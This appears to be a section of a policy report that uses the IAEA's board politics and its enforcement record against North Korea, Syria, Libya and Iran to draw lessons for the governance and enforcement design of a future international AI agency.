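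Because no list assigns states to regions, a state belongs to a region only if the other states there let it in. In September 2026, 12 members had no regional group and so could not stand for election to the Board. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent more than 30 years trying to join one. The Far East group admitted it in 2025, after Kazakhstan announced that it would run against the Philippines for a Board seat.

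When China joined the IAEA in 1984, the Board backed an extra designated seat for it unanimously and without discussion. By then, African and Asian states had been asking for more elected seats for seven years.

### Majority votes and the habit of consensus

Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions, including a non-compliance finding, need only a simple majority of those voting, so abstentions do not count. The budget needs a two-thirds majority. In practice, members usually negotiate until nobody objects, a custom diplomats call the "Vienna Spirit". But Fyhr, who works at Finland's mission to the UN organisations in Vienna, writes in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* (2024) that the custom has come under strain in recent years and that votes have become more common.

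Consensus gives a decision more weight, because a state cannot easily dismiss a finding that its allies accepted. But requiring consensus also lets a few governments delay a decision or weaken its wording. A vote is quicker, but the losing side can point to the members that opposed the decision or abstained. The Board adopted its early resolutions on Iran by consensus and has voted on the important ones since September 2005.

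Majorities have also overlooked the rules on seats. In June 1977 the Board gave Egypt the designated African seat that South Africa had held for 20 years. South Africa was clearly more advanced in nuclear technology, since it mined uranium and had built a pilot enrichment plant, while Egypt had one small research reactor. Most members objected to apartheid and were willing to overlook the technical criterion. South Africa was secretly working on a bomb at the time, but that was not why it lost the seat. It returned to the Board after apartheid ended.

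The General Conference took a similar step against Israel, which had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In September 1982 a narrow majority rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The American delegation walked out, and the United States, the agency's largest contributor, suspended its participation and payments. It returned early in 1983, after Director General Hans Blix confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

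### South Korea, Egypt and Iran

Critics have also accused the Board of letting politics influence its judgements on safeguards, particularly in 2004 and 2005. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s, all without declaring it. In November the Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council. In early 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material and some small experiments, and the Board again made no finding of non-compliance.

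In September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Iran and many developing countries saw a double standard, because the Board had made no such finding against South Korea or Egypt, both American allies.

The Board's defenders reply that the cases were very different. South Korea's experiments involved tiny quantities, and it reported them itself once its Additional Protocol had come into force. Iran had hidden a much larger programme for 18 years, bought centrifuge designs on the black market and repeatedly changed its story. The Board had also been patient with Iran. The Director General had described many of Iran's breaches by November 2003, but the Board delayed a finding for almost two years while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Tehran.

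These differences justify treating Iran more severely, but they do not explain why the Board did not find South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance. In 1992 the Board reported Romania to the Security Council, for information only, over about 100 milligrams of plutonium that the Ceaușescu government had separated before it fell. In 2004 it found Libya in non-compliance and, in the same resolution, praised it for giving up its weapons programme. The Board could have treated South Korea in the same way. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, has criticised it for not doing so.

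The Statute does not define non-compliance, so the Board was probably entitled to ignore small breaches. But the Board never said which breaches were small enough to ignore, which let Iran argue that it was really judging states by how friendly they were with the United States.

India's vote on Iran strengthened that suspicion. Two months earlier, the United States had offered India civilian nuclear trade, although India had never joined the NPT. The offer needed approval from Congress, where some members warned that India would lose the deal if it sided with Iran. India voted for the resolution, then said it did not agree that Iran was in non-compliance. In February 2006 it voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Stephen Rademaker, a former US assistant secretary of state, said in New Delhi a year later that the United States had coerced both votes. The Indian government denied acting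 under pressure.

Both resolutions would have passed without India, but its support helped the United States. Because India was a leading developing country, Iran found it harder to present the dispute as one between the West and everyone else.

### The Director General

The Director General serves a renewable four-year term. In a contested race, the Board holds secret ballots until a candidate wins two thirds of the votes. No single state therefore has a veto, but any twelve of the 35 members can together block a candidate.

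Although the Director General works under the Board's control, he has a good deal of influence over it because he signs the reports it acts on. In his November 2003 report on Iran, for example, Mohamed ElBaradei added that there was no evidence so far of a link to a weapons programme. American officials, who wanted the Security Council to take up the case, publicly disputed that statement.

Hans Blix, a former Swedish foreign minister, became Director General in 1981 as a compromise after the Board deadlocked over other candidates, and he stayed for 16 years. In 1993 he demanded a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea was a weak state and the United States supported the demand, so the episode does not show whether he would have defied a strong one.

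Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer who became Director General in 1997, defied a powerful member state when he contradicted the United States over Iraq. The Bush administration opposed giving him a third term in 2005, officially because it thought two terms were enough. *The Washington Post* reported that the administration had listened to his phone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for grounds to remove him. The administration failed to find a rival candidate or enough votes, and dropped its opposition that June. The Board then reappointed him by consensus.

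In April 2002 the United States called a special meeting of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, and persuaded member states to dismiss its first head, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. Bustani had wanted to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which might have complicated American plans for a war. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but by then he had a successor. The United States had no veto over the head of either the OPCW or the IAEA. It was able to remove Bustani because it could assemble a majority against him, which it could not do against ElBaradei.

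Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, won the 2009 election with exactly the two-thirds majority he needed. In a cable that October, later released by WikiLeaks, the American mission in Vienna described him as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including Iran. The cable is good evidence of what American diplomats believed, but Amano, newly elected, had reason to sound agreeable to the agency's largest contributor. His record in office was more mixed. His 2011 report on Iran's past weapons research was harsher than anything ElBaradei had published. But after President Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, Amano continued to report that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, which did not help Washington's case.

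### Grossi's campaign for the United Nations

Grossi was in an unusual position in 2026 because he was running for UN Secretary-General while still responsible for reporting on Iran. A candidate needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, all of which also sit on the IAEA's Board. *Von Wien nach New York* (Steiner 2026) quotes him as calling impartiality one of the hardest challenges and saying that he wants to check facts, not take sides.

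Grossi's campaign for UN Secretary-General was in trouble by the end of November. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026) put him second, with nine votes in favour and four against. In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, he fell to fourth, with seven in favour. Diario Panorama's *Rafael Grossi sigue en carrera por la ONU* reports eight votes against him, three of them from permanent members. Perfil's *Bloqueo en Naciones Unidas* (2026) names the three as Britain, China and Russia.

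These results come from leaks and may not be exact. Perfil reports that only the United States opposed the leader, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, while Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reports that two permanent members did. *The Race for Secretary General is Narrowing* (Goldberg, 2026) says that permanent members had already opposed all four leading candidates in earlier polls. Grossi was therefore still in the race, but he needed three permanent members to change their minds.

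The opposition to Grossi may have had little to do with nuclear inspections. Analysts cited by Al Jazeera thought China and Russia were unlikely to support him because he was so close to Washington. Política Argentina's *Grossi cae en la ONU* (2026) connects his fall to Argentine President Javier Milei's attacks on the UN and Milei's quarrel with Britain over the Falkland Islands.

The campaign still gave Grossi a conflict of interest. He needed the support of the United States, which had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and of Russia and China, which usually defend Iran. These pressures conflicted, and no public evidence shows that he altered a report to please anyone. But Iran already accused the IAEA of bias, and his candidacy gave other governments a reason to take the accusation more seriously. An AI agency could easily avoid the problem by barring its head from seeking another international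 post while in office. A single, longer term would also keep governments from pressuring the head by threatening to refuse reappointment, as the United States tried to do with ElBaradei.

### Who would sit on an AI agency's board

If an AI agency reserved seats for the countries most advanced in AI, the United States and China would certainly qualify. The nuclear precedent suggests that they and the other founding leaders would keep their seats for decades. But reserved seats would give powerful countries a reason to join, and a board without the United States and China could do little about frontier AI.

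The arrangement would cause more trouble for AI than it has for nuclear technology. The five nuclear-weapon states mostly judge other countries, because their own agreements with the IAEA cover so little. On an AI board, the states with reserved seats would be the ones whose companies most needed inspecting. The IAEA's Statute does not require a member to recuse itself when the Board considers its case, so an AI agency would need to add such a rule.

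Standing aside would not be enough to reassure China. The United States has more allies among advanced economies, so China would expect to lose a close vote. The Soviet Union had the same worry in 1961, when it complained that the Western powers had an "automatic voting majority" on the IAEA's Board. It suggested dividing the seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but the other members did not agree. China might demand an equal split of seats or a veto, and either could leave the agency unable to rule against China or the United States.

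Countries below the top two would be hard to rank, because a country might claim a seat based on its models, data centres, researchers or chip factories. The IAEA's first Board set aside seats for uranium producers such as Belgium and Portugal, and the AI equivalent would be the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines. Taiwan would have one of the strongest claims, but China would almost certainly refuse to accept it as an equal member.

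The founders could have the agency recalculate the seats every few years. Spain proposed something similar for the IAEA in 1982, with designated seats based on verified nuclear generating capacity. Total computing power would be the obvious measure for AI, but governments would then have a reason to build more of it, and countries that chose to go slowly would lose influence. Whatever formula the founders chose, they should probably keep it out of the treaty. The IAEA's Board can change its own rules of procedure by a two-thirds vote, whereas the 1999 amendment is still not in force after 27 years because too few national governments have accepted it.

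An AI agency's board would also have to meet often. The IAEA's Board holds no regular meeting between November and March, and on that schedule a developer could start and finish a three-month training run between meetings. Members can call an extra meeting, but an AI agency might need a small group of them permanently on call, which would be hard to reconcile with poorer countries' demand for more seats. In the 1980s the United States opposed a 44-member IAEA Board partly because it thought so many members would struggle to reach consensus.

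### Separating the facts from the vote

A technical panel could decide the facts before governments voted. It might find, for example, that a data centre had carried out a large undeclared training run, or that the operator had prevented inspectors from checking whether it had. The board would then decide how serious this was and what to do. If the IAEA had worked this way, South Korea and Egypt would probably have received formal findings with mild consequences, and Iran would have had less to complain about.

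The panel could be purely advisory, in which case the board could ignore its findings but would have to do so openly. If the panel were stronger, its findings would stand unless a large majority of the board rejected them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) goes further. Its panels' rulings on trade disputes need the support of only one member, which the winner always gives, to take effect unless someone appeals.

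The WTO's experience also shows that a powerful member may obstruct a strong panel. The United States believed that the organisation's appeal judges were exceeding their powers, and from 2017 it blocked the appointment of new ones. By December 2019 too few were left to hear a case. The United States and China would have even more at stake in a ruling on frontier AI, and either might refuse to join an agency whose experts it could not overrule. Governments would also fight over who sat on the panel, since many of the people best able to judge frontier models work for the companies that build them.

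An advisory panel would therefore be much easier for the leading AI states to accept, provided it could publish its conclusions without revealing trade secrets or intelligence sources. The panel could not stop a government from trading its vote for something else, as Rademaker said India had done. But other governments could compare the vote with the panel's conclusions, and a board that let off a friendly state would have to explain why.

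## Enforcement: the Security Council and North Korea

Once the Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it has few ways to make the state comply. The IAEA Statute's own penalties are the loss of assistance and materials (Article XII.C) and of membership rights (Article XIX). These hurt only a state that values the agency's help or its own vote there. A state can also avoid them by leaving the agency, which requires only written notice.

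Stronger penalties have to come from the UN Security Council, the only body that can order every country to impose sanctions. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto such penalties. In January 1992 the Council's members promised to take "appropriate measures" whenever the IAEA notified them of a violation, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an extract from Fischer's history of the agency. Apart from defeated Iraq, the first such case was North Korea, a year later.

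### The plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union made this a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. The treaty gave North Korea 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but the agreement did not take effect until April 1992. North Korea then declared a small reactor at Yongbyon, a plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. One of the larger reactors could have produced 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

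North Korea showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had extracted all of it in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the extraction plant. If both came from the same operation, their isotopes should have matched, but they did not. In a briefing to the Security Council, which the IAEA (1993) published, Director General Hans Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch implied that there was more of both than the inspectors had seen.

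Inspectors can also estimate when plutonium was separated. One of its isotopes slowly decays into americium, which separation removes, so the amount of americium indicates roughly how long ago the separation took place. The IAEA's analyses suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times rather than once, but they could not establish whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

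To find out, the inspectors needed the rest of the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. A significant quantity of 8 kg would therefore leave about 1,600 cubic metres. American satellite images showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. IAEA officials had visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building containing military equipment. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which North Korea had since hidden with landscaping. At the other site, North Korea had covered the ground with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

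### A refused inspection and a mild resolution

The IAEA first asked for an informal visit. When that failed, Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, the first time the agency had tried to use this power at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both sites were military. The Board looked at the satellite images in a closed session and backed Blix without a vote. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

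The Council responded on 11 May with Resolution 825, which passed 13–0, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to honour its safeguards agreement but set no deadline and named no penalty. In June, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal from the NPT one day before it was due to take effect. North Korea then let inspectors maintain their seals and cameras but not carry out full inspections.

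In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the small reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out the reactor's history. An orderly unloading might have shown whether this was the first load of fuel, as North Korea claimed, or a replacement for one from which it had already extracted plutonium. On 10 June the Board used one of its own penalties and suspended all non-medical aid. North Korea left the IAEA three days later. The United States proposed increasingly severe UN sanctions, and North Korea repeated an earlier warning that sanctions would mean war.

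Former US president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang on 17 June, and his visit led to a deal, the Agreed Framework, that October. North Korea would freeze its reactors and extraction plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would supply fuel oil and two modern power reactors, at a cost of about $4 billion. IAEA inspectors could monitor the freeze, but they would have to wait at least five to seven years to see the two waste sites.

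Critics in the United States complained that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it had already promised not to do. Fischer thinks the United States had decided it could live with uncertainty about past plutonium production but not with more production. The plutonium freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors. The deal achieved much more than Resolution 825, although it left the original violation unexplained. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) mentions 17 rounds of technical talks that made no progress on the main questions.

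### Withdrawal from the NPT

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The consortium stopped the oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment. On 22 December North Korea began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. Article X of the treaty allows a state to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but the state must give three months' notice and explain its reasons. *NPT Withdrawal* explains that the notice period is meant to give the Security Council time to deal with any threat to peace. North Korea argued that it had already used up all but one day of the period in 1993.

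The treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022) explains that if North Korea is still a party, its comprehensive safeguards agreement remains in force. If it is not, a 1977 agreement applies, which covers only a research reactor and one other small facility.

The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again on 12 February 2003. Mohamed ElBaradei, by then Director General, said he did not expect the Council to seek sanctions, according to PBS (2003). The Council first passed the report to its members' experts. On 9 April it discussed the report behind closed doors but could not agree even on a statement. China and Russia opposed one because they feared it would escalate the crisis, RFE/RL (2003) reported. Talks among six countries, including North Korea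 and the United States, began later that year and gave the Council another reason to wait. ElBaradei complained that the agency's reports had met with "little to no response" (UN News, *Inspections, diplomacy can help keep nuclear proliferation in check*, 2004).

In July 2006, after North Korea tested several missiles, the Council told all countries to stop supplying its missile programme. In October North Korea tested a nuclear bomb, and the Council imposed much broader sanctions within days. Those sanctions came more than 13 years after the Board first found North Korea in non-compliance.

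### Sanctions without inspectors

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007, after the six-country talks produced a deal to shut the site down. In April 2009 the Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and the next day North Korea told the inspectors to leave. None have been back since. In November 2010 North Korea showed foreign visitors an enrichment plant and said it held about 2,000 centrifuges. The Council tightened sanctions after further nuclear tests in 2009, 2013, 2016 and 2017.

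In 1994, 2002 and 2009, North Korea withdrew cooperation from the IAEA within weeks, or even days, of coming under outside pressure. It may have wanted an excuse each time. But the sequence suggests that inspectors are an easy target for retaliation, because a state under pressure can remove them with little harm to itself.

Russia later used its Council veto to weaken the sanctions. A panel of experts had reported twice a year on how well countries were enforcing them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which expired on 30 April. By then Russia had a strong motive to protect North Korea, which was supplying it with weapons for the war in Ukraine. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement that October. Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, says in its *August 2026 Monthly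 Forecast* (2026) that the new team has issued two reports and that some Council members give it less authority than the old panel.

The sanctions are still binding because they have no expiry date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. The panel needed regular renewal, so a single veto ended it. The founders of an AI agency should therefore avoid giving its inspectors a mandate that lapses unless every great power agrees to extend it.

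The IAEA now follows North Korea's programme through satellite images and published material. In its August 2026 report, it identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un with satellite images of the building under construction. The plant could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026). If each cascade is as large as those the 2010 visitors were told about, 28 would contain more than 9,000 centrifuges. But Financial News (2026) reports that the IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contains or how well they work.

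In November 2026 Grossi said that North Korea had also finished the outside of another extension to its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, about six weeks after starting work (The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026)). He had estimated in April that the country had "a few dozen" warheads.

### Syria and Libya

Syria's case produced even less action. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert at Dair Alzour. American officials said months later that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria allowed the IAEA one visit, in June 2008, and inspectors found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused them further access. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

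The Board found Syria in non-compliance that June by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, arguing that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Security Council discussed the report in July and did nothing. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the next year its successor promised inspectors the access to the suspected sites that the referral had failed to secure.

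Libya gave up its weapons programme without pressure from the Council over nuclear weapons. It had accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1980 but secretly bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence agencies found out, and in October 2003 a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was diverted and searched. Libya was already in secret talks with both governments and wanted an end to American sanctions. It renounced the programme that December, and the United States flew much of the equipment out while IAEA inspectors verified what Libya had possessed. VOA reported in 2004 that ElBaradei cited the case as a success for diplomacy and verification.

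Libya became a less attractive example of disarmament in 2011, when NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade.

### Did detection fail, or enforcement?

| Case | How the violation came to light | What the Security Council did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
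| North Korea's plutonium | IAEA samples in 1992, then American satellite images | Called on it to comply | An eight-year freeze, negotiated by the United States |
| North Korea's enrichment | American intelligence and talks in 2002 | Nothing until 2006 | A growing arsenal |
| Syria's reactor | Israeli and American intelligence | Nothing | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Libya's centrifuges | American and British intelligence | Welcomed Libya's decision to disarm | Libya gave up the programme |

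IAEA inspectors found North Korea's plutonium discrepancy within months of arriving, using techniques the agency had developed after its failure in Iraq. But the agency did not discover North Korea's uranium enrichment, Syria's reactor or Libya's centrifuges by itself, so its detection was often poor.

Better detection would probably not have changed the outcome in North Korea. The Security Council knew enough to act in 1993 and again in 2003, but its members did not agree on what to do. Harsh sanctions might have started a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. These were serious reasons for caution, and they would have existed even without a veto.

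Libya is the opposite case. The IAEA missed its programme, but two powerful governments had the evidence and something to offer. Both Libya and North Korea support Wasil's view that enforcement depends on the great powers, but the violator's own vulnerability also seems to matter. Libya had no neighbour willing to protect it and could not threaten a major city.

### How the veto would affect an AI agency

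If an AI agency found that the United States or China had hidden a large training run, it could report this to the Security Council, where the accused government could veto any penalty. Either government could also protect its partners, as Russia has protected North Korea. The United States, for example, might hesitate to punish a Gulf state whose data centres American companies depended on. The agency's own penalties would have little effect on the United States or China, because neither would need the chips, models or training the agency provided.

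The Council would also be too slow. The Board took 11 months after receiving North Korea's first declaration to find it in non-compliance, which was quick by diplomatic standards. A developer could complete several three-month training runs in that time.

A country that left an AI treaty would keep everything it had gained as a member, just as North Korea kept its reactor and extraction plant. An AI developer would keep its chips, staff and models, and anything it had learned from shared research. If the treaty copied the NPT's three months' notice, a country could announce its departure on the day it began a banned training run and be free of its obligations by the time the run finished.

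The founders could require a year's notice of withdrawal and forbid a member to leave while inspectors were investigating it. They could also make inspections of imported chips permanent, even if the buyer left the treaty. The 1977 agreement on North Korea's research reactor is a partial precedent because it does not depend on NPT membership, but North Korea ignores that agreement too. Such terms would mainly help other countries justify and coordinate a response, and could not remove a country's knowledge of how to train a model.

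### Penalties that avoid the veto

One way round the veto is to agree on penalties in advance. Pierre Goldschmidt, the former head of IAEA safeguards, proposed a standing Security Council resolution that would automatically authorise three steps against any state the IAEA found in non-compliance, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Containing Crises in the Nuclear Non-Pro Regime* (2006). In a later version, Goldschmidt (2008) drafted a temporary protocol that would give inspectors wider powers in a country that was not fully cooperating. The Council has never adopted the scheme, which would require permanent members to give up their chance to protect a friendly state before knowing which state would be affected.

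They did accept something similar for one country. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let its parties restore UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not block their return. In September 2025 only four members voted to continue the suspension, and the sanctions returned. China and Russia dispute that result. In July 2026 they voted against putting the subject on the Council's agenda, as the transcript of the United Nations' *Non-proliferation* meeting shows, but they lost because the veto does not apply to votes on procedure. A penalty can therefore take legal effect automatically while large countries refuse to apply it.

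Automatic penalties also need someone to decide whether a violation has occurred. *Inspections and Their Enforcement*, a law article, notes that the Council's resolutions on Kosovo and Iraq did not specify who would make that decision. In an AI agency, the board would probably decide, and a finding that led directly to sanctions would be much harder to pass than one that led only to a discussion.

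Chip suppliers could act without the UN, as they would under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. A few governments could stop sales within days. The threat of a cutoff would be strong against a country that imports all its chips and wants to stay near the frontier.

A ban on chip sales would be much weaker against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The United States is one of the suppliers and would be unlikely to cut itself off. China has already lost access to many advanced chips and is making its own, so it has less to lose. A ban also doesn't affect chips that a country has already installed, which might be enough for the project that caused the alarm. Built-in off-switches would solve this problem once they were ready, but few governments would want a rival to be able to switch off their data centres.

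Oil deliveries gave North Korea a reason to keep its nuclear freeze, and after they stopped in 2002, it expelled the inspectors. A chip supplier that ended all sales at once could provoke the same response from a buyer. It would do better to reduce sales in stages and state exactly what the buyer must do to restore them, so that the buyer still has something to lose by expelling inspectors.

The most realistic penalty for a violation by the United States or China is for the other to stop complying too. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow worked this way, with no court or council to punish violations. If China found that an American company had broken an agreed limit on training runs, it could exceed the limit itself. This response needs no vote and cannot be vetoed, and both governments would know the penalty in advance.

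The penalty would also restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. It would deter cheating only if a secret project could not gain a decisive lead before the other side discovered it. A few extra warheads made little difference to two countries that already had thousands. Nobody knows whether a few months' lead in AI would matter as little, so an agreement that relied on this penalty would need inspectors who could detect a violation within weeks.

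## Iran: two decades of inspection and its limits

Iran admitted IAEA inspectors for more than 20 years and has never tested a nuclear weapon, whereas North Korea expelled them before its first test. Israel and the United States still bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have seen little of its programme since. For long periods the inspectors had good access to Iran's declared plants, but governments could not agree on what to do about the findings.

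### From Natanz to the first sanctions

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Under the rule Iran then followed, a state did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building it in secret was not itself a violation. But inspectors who arrived in February 2003 learned that Iran had also imported uranium and tested centrifuges without declaring either, which did break its safeguards agreement.

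Iran then accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, but it stopped applying the rule in 2007. Western governments still list this among Iran's breaches, as in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Iran also applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, according to the IAEA (2025). The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, the same month Iran stopped applying the Protocol.

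The UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December when it refused. The Council tightened them in 2007, 2008 and 2010, with Russia and China voting in favour each time. Iran kept enriching, and its installed centrifuges rose from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. Inspectors measured what the declared centrifuges produced, but they did not discover Fordow, a second enrichment plant, built under a mountain, which the American, British and French leaders exposed in 2009.

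### The 2015 deal

Comprehensive safeguards do not limit how far a state may enrich uranium, as long as it declares the material and keeps it out of weapons. Iran's 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, added limits. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it in the form used for enrichment. It also removed about two thirds of its centrifuges.

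The deal widened monitoring too. Iran applied the Additional Protocol again from January 2016, and inspectors tracked uranium from the mill onwards and monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts. A hidden plant would therefore have needed a secret source of both uranium and machines. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, a commission of the deal's eight participants, including the European Union, could settle the dispute. A decision needed only five votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block it. The whole process could take no more than 24 days.

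President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring, and that April it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a level that takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* describes the failure of talks to revive the deal in 2022. By May 2024 Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for three bombs, if it enriched the material further.

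### How snapback worked

The drafters of the 2015 deal expected that Russia or China might one day veto new sanctions on Iran, so they created a process in which a veto could only help to restore the old ones. If a participant complained of "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return automatically unless the UN Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

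The United States tried to use this procedure in 2020, but nearly all the Council's other members said it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany had not left, and they started the 30-day process on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure was due to expire. After the Council declined to keep the sanctions lifted, Russia and China proposed delaying the matter until 18 April 2026. Middle East Eye reports that nine members voted against the delay and two abstained. Six earlier resolutions came back into force at the end of September.

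Inspection made it easier to justify restoring UN sanctions on Iran. Britain later cited more than 60 IAEA reports on Iran's nuclear escalation when it defended the decision at the United Nations. Applying the sanctions has been harder. In September 2026 Russia and China opposed reviving the committee that oversees them, and Russia's ambassador said his country would not let sanctions return "under any circumstances" (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)).

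### The finding of June 2025 and the first strikes

Since 2019 the IAEA had been asking Iran to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared as nuclear sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board decided that Iran's failure to do so was non-compliance. Iran responded that it would open a new enrichment site and upgrade the centrifuges at Fordow, according to DW.

Israel began bombing the day after the Board's vote. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and the fighting stopped two days later. Israel had been preparing its attack for months, so the vote is unlikely to have caused it, but Iranian officials almost certainly noticed the timing.

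The Board's resolution of November 2025 (IAEA, 2025) dates the finding to 12 June 2025, and the resolution it passed in June 2026 refers back to it. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) appears to be mistaken in placing the finding in June 2026, after the strikes, and attributing it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. The correct date matters because it places the finding, which concerned unexplained uranium, before the strikes and the later dispute over access to the damaged plants.

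An Iranian law suspending inspectors' access took effect on 2 July 2025 (EU, 2025). On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Iran never carried them out, and it formally ended the agreement after the Board criticized it in another resolution in November (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran did let inspectors return to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power plant.

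### The second war and the referral

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety and stopped all verification in the country. The main enrichment plants were already in ruins, but the attackers hit a heavy-water plant, a uranium-ore processing plant and a centrifuge factory, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). Iran counts 17 waves of strikes on its safeguarded sites over two years. One strike landed 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, according to Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*.

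In June 2026 the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). Iran insisted on keeping the key sites closed until a final deal. According to Iran, the United States resumed its attacks three weeks after the signing.

On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The sponsors said in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the IAEA Statute had required this since the finding, but the Board had repeatedly put it off to give Iran time. The delay lasted 15 months, compared with just over four in 2005–06.

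| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Told Iran to account for its uranium and comply in full | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeated those demands | 21 | 3 | 10 |
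| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China voted for the 2006 referral, and sanctions followed within the year, but both countries opposed all four recent resolutions. The Security Council met on 27 October 2026, and Grossi asked Iran for access "without any further delay", but the new referral had little practical effect because either country could veto new sanctions (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

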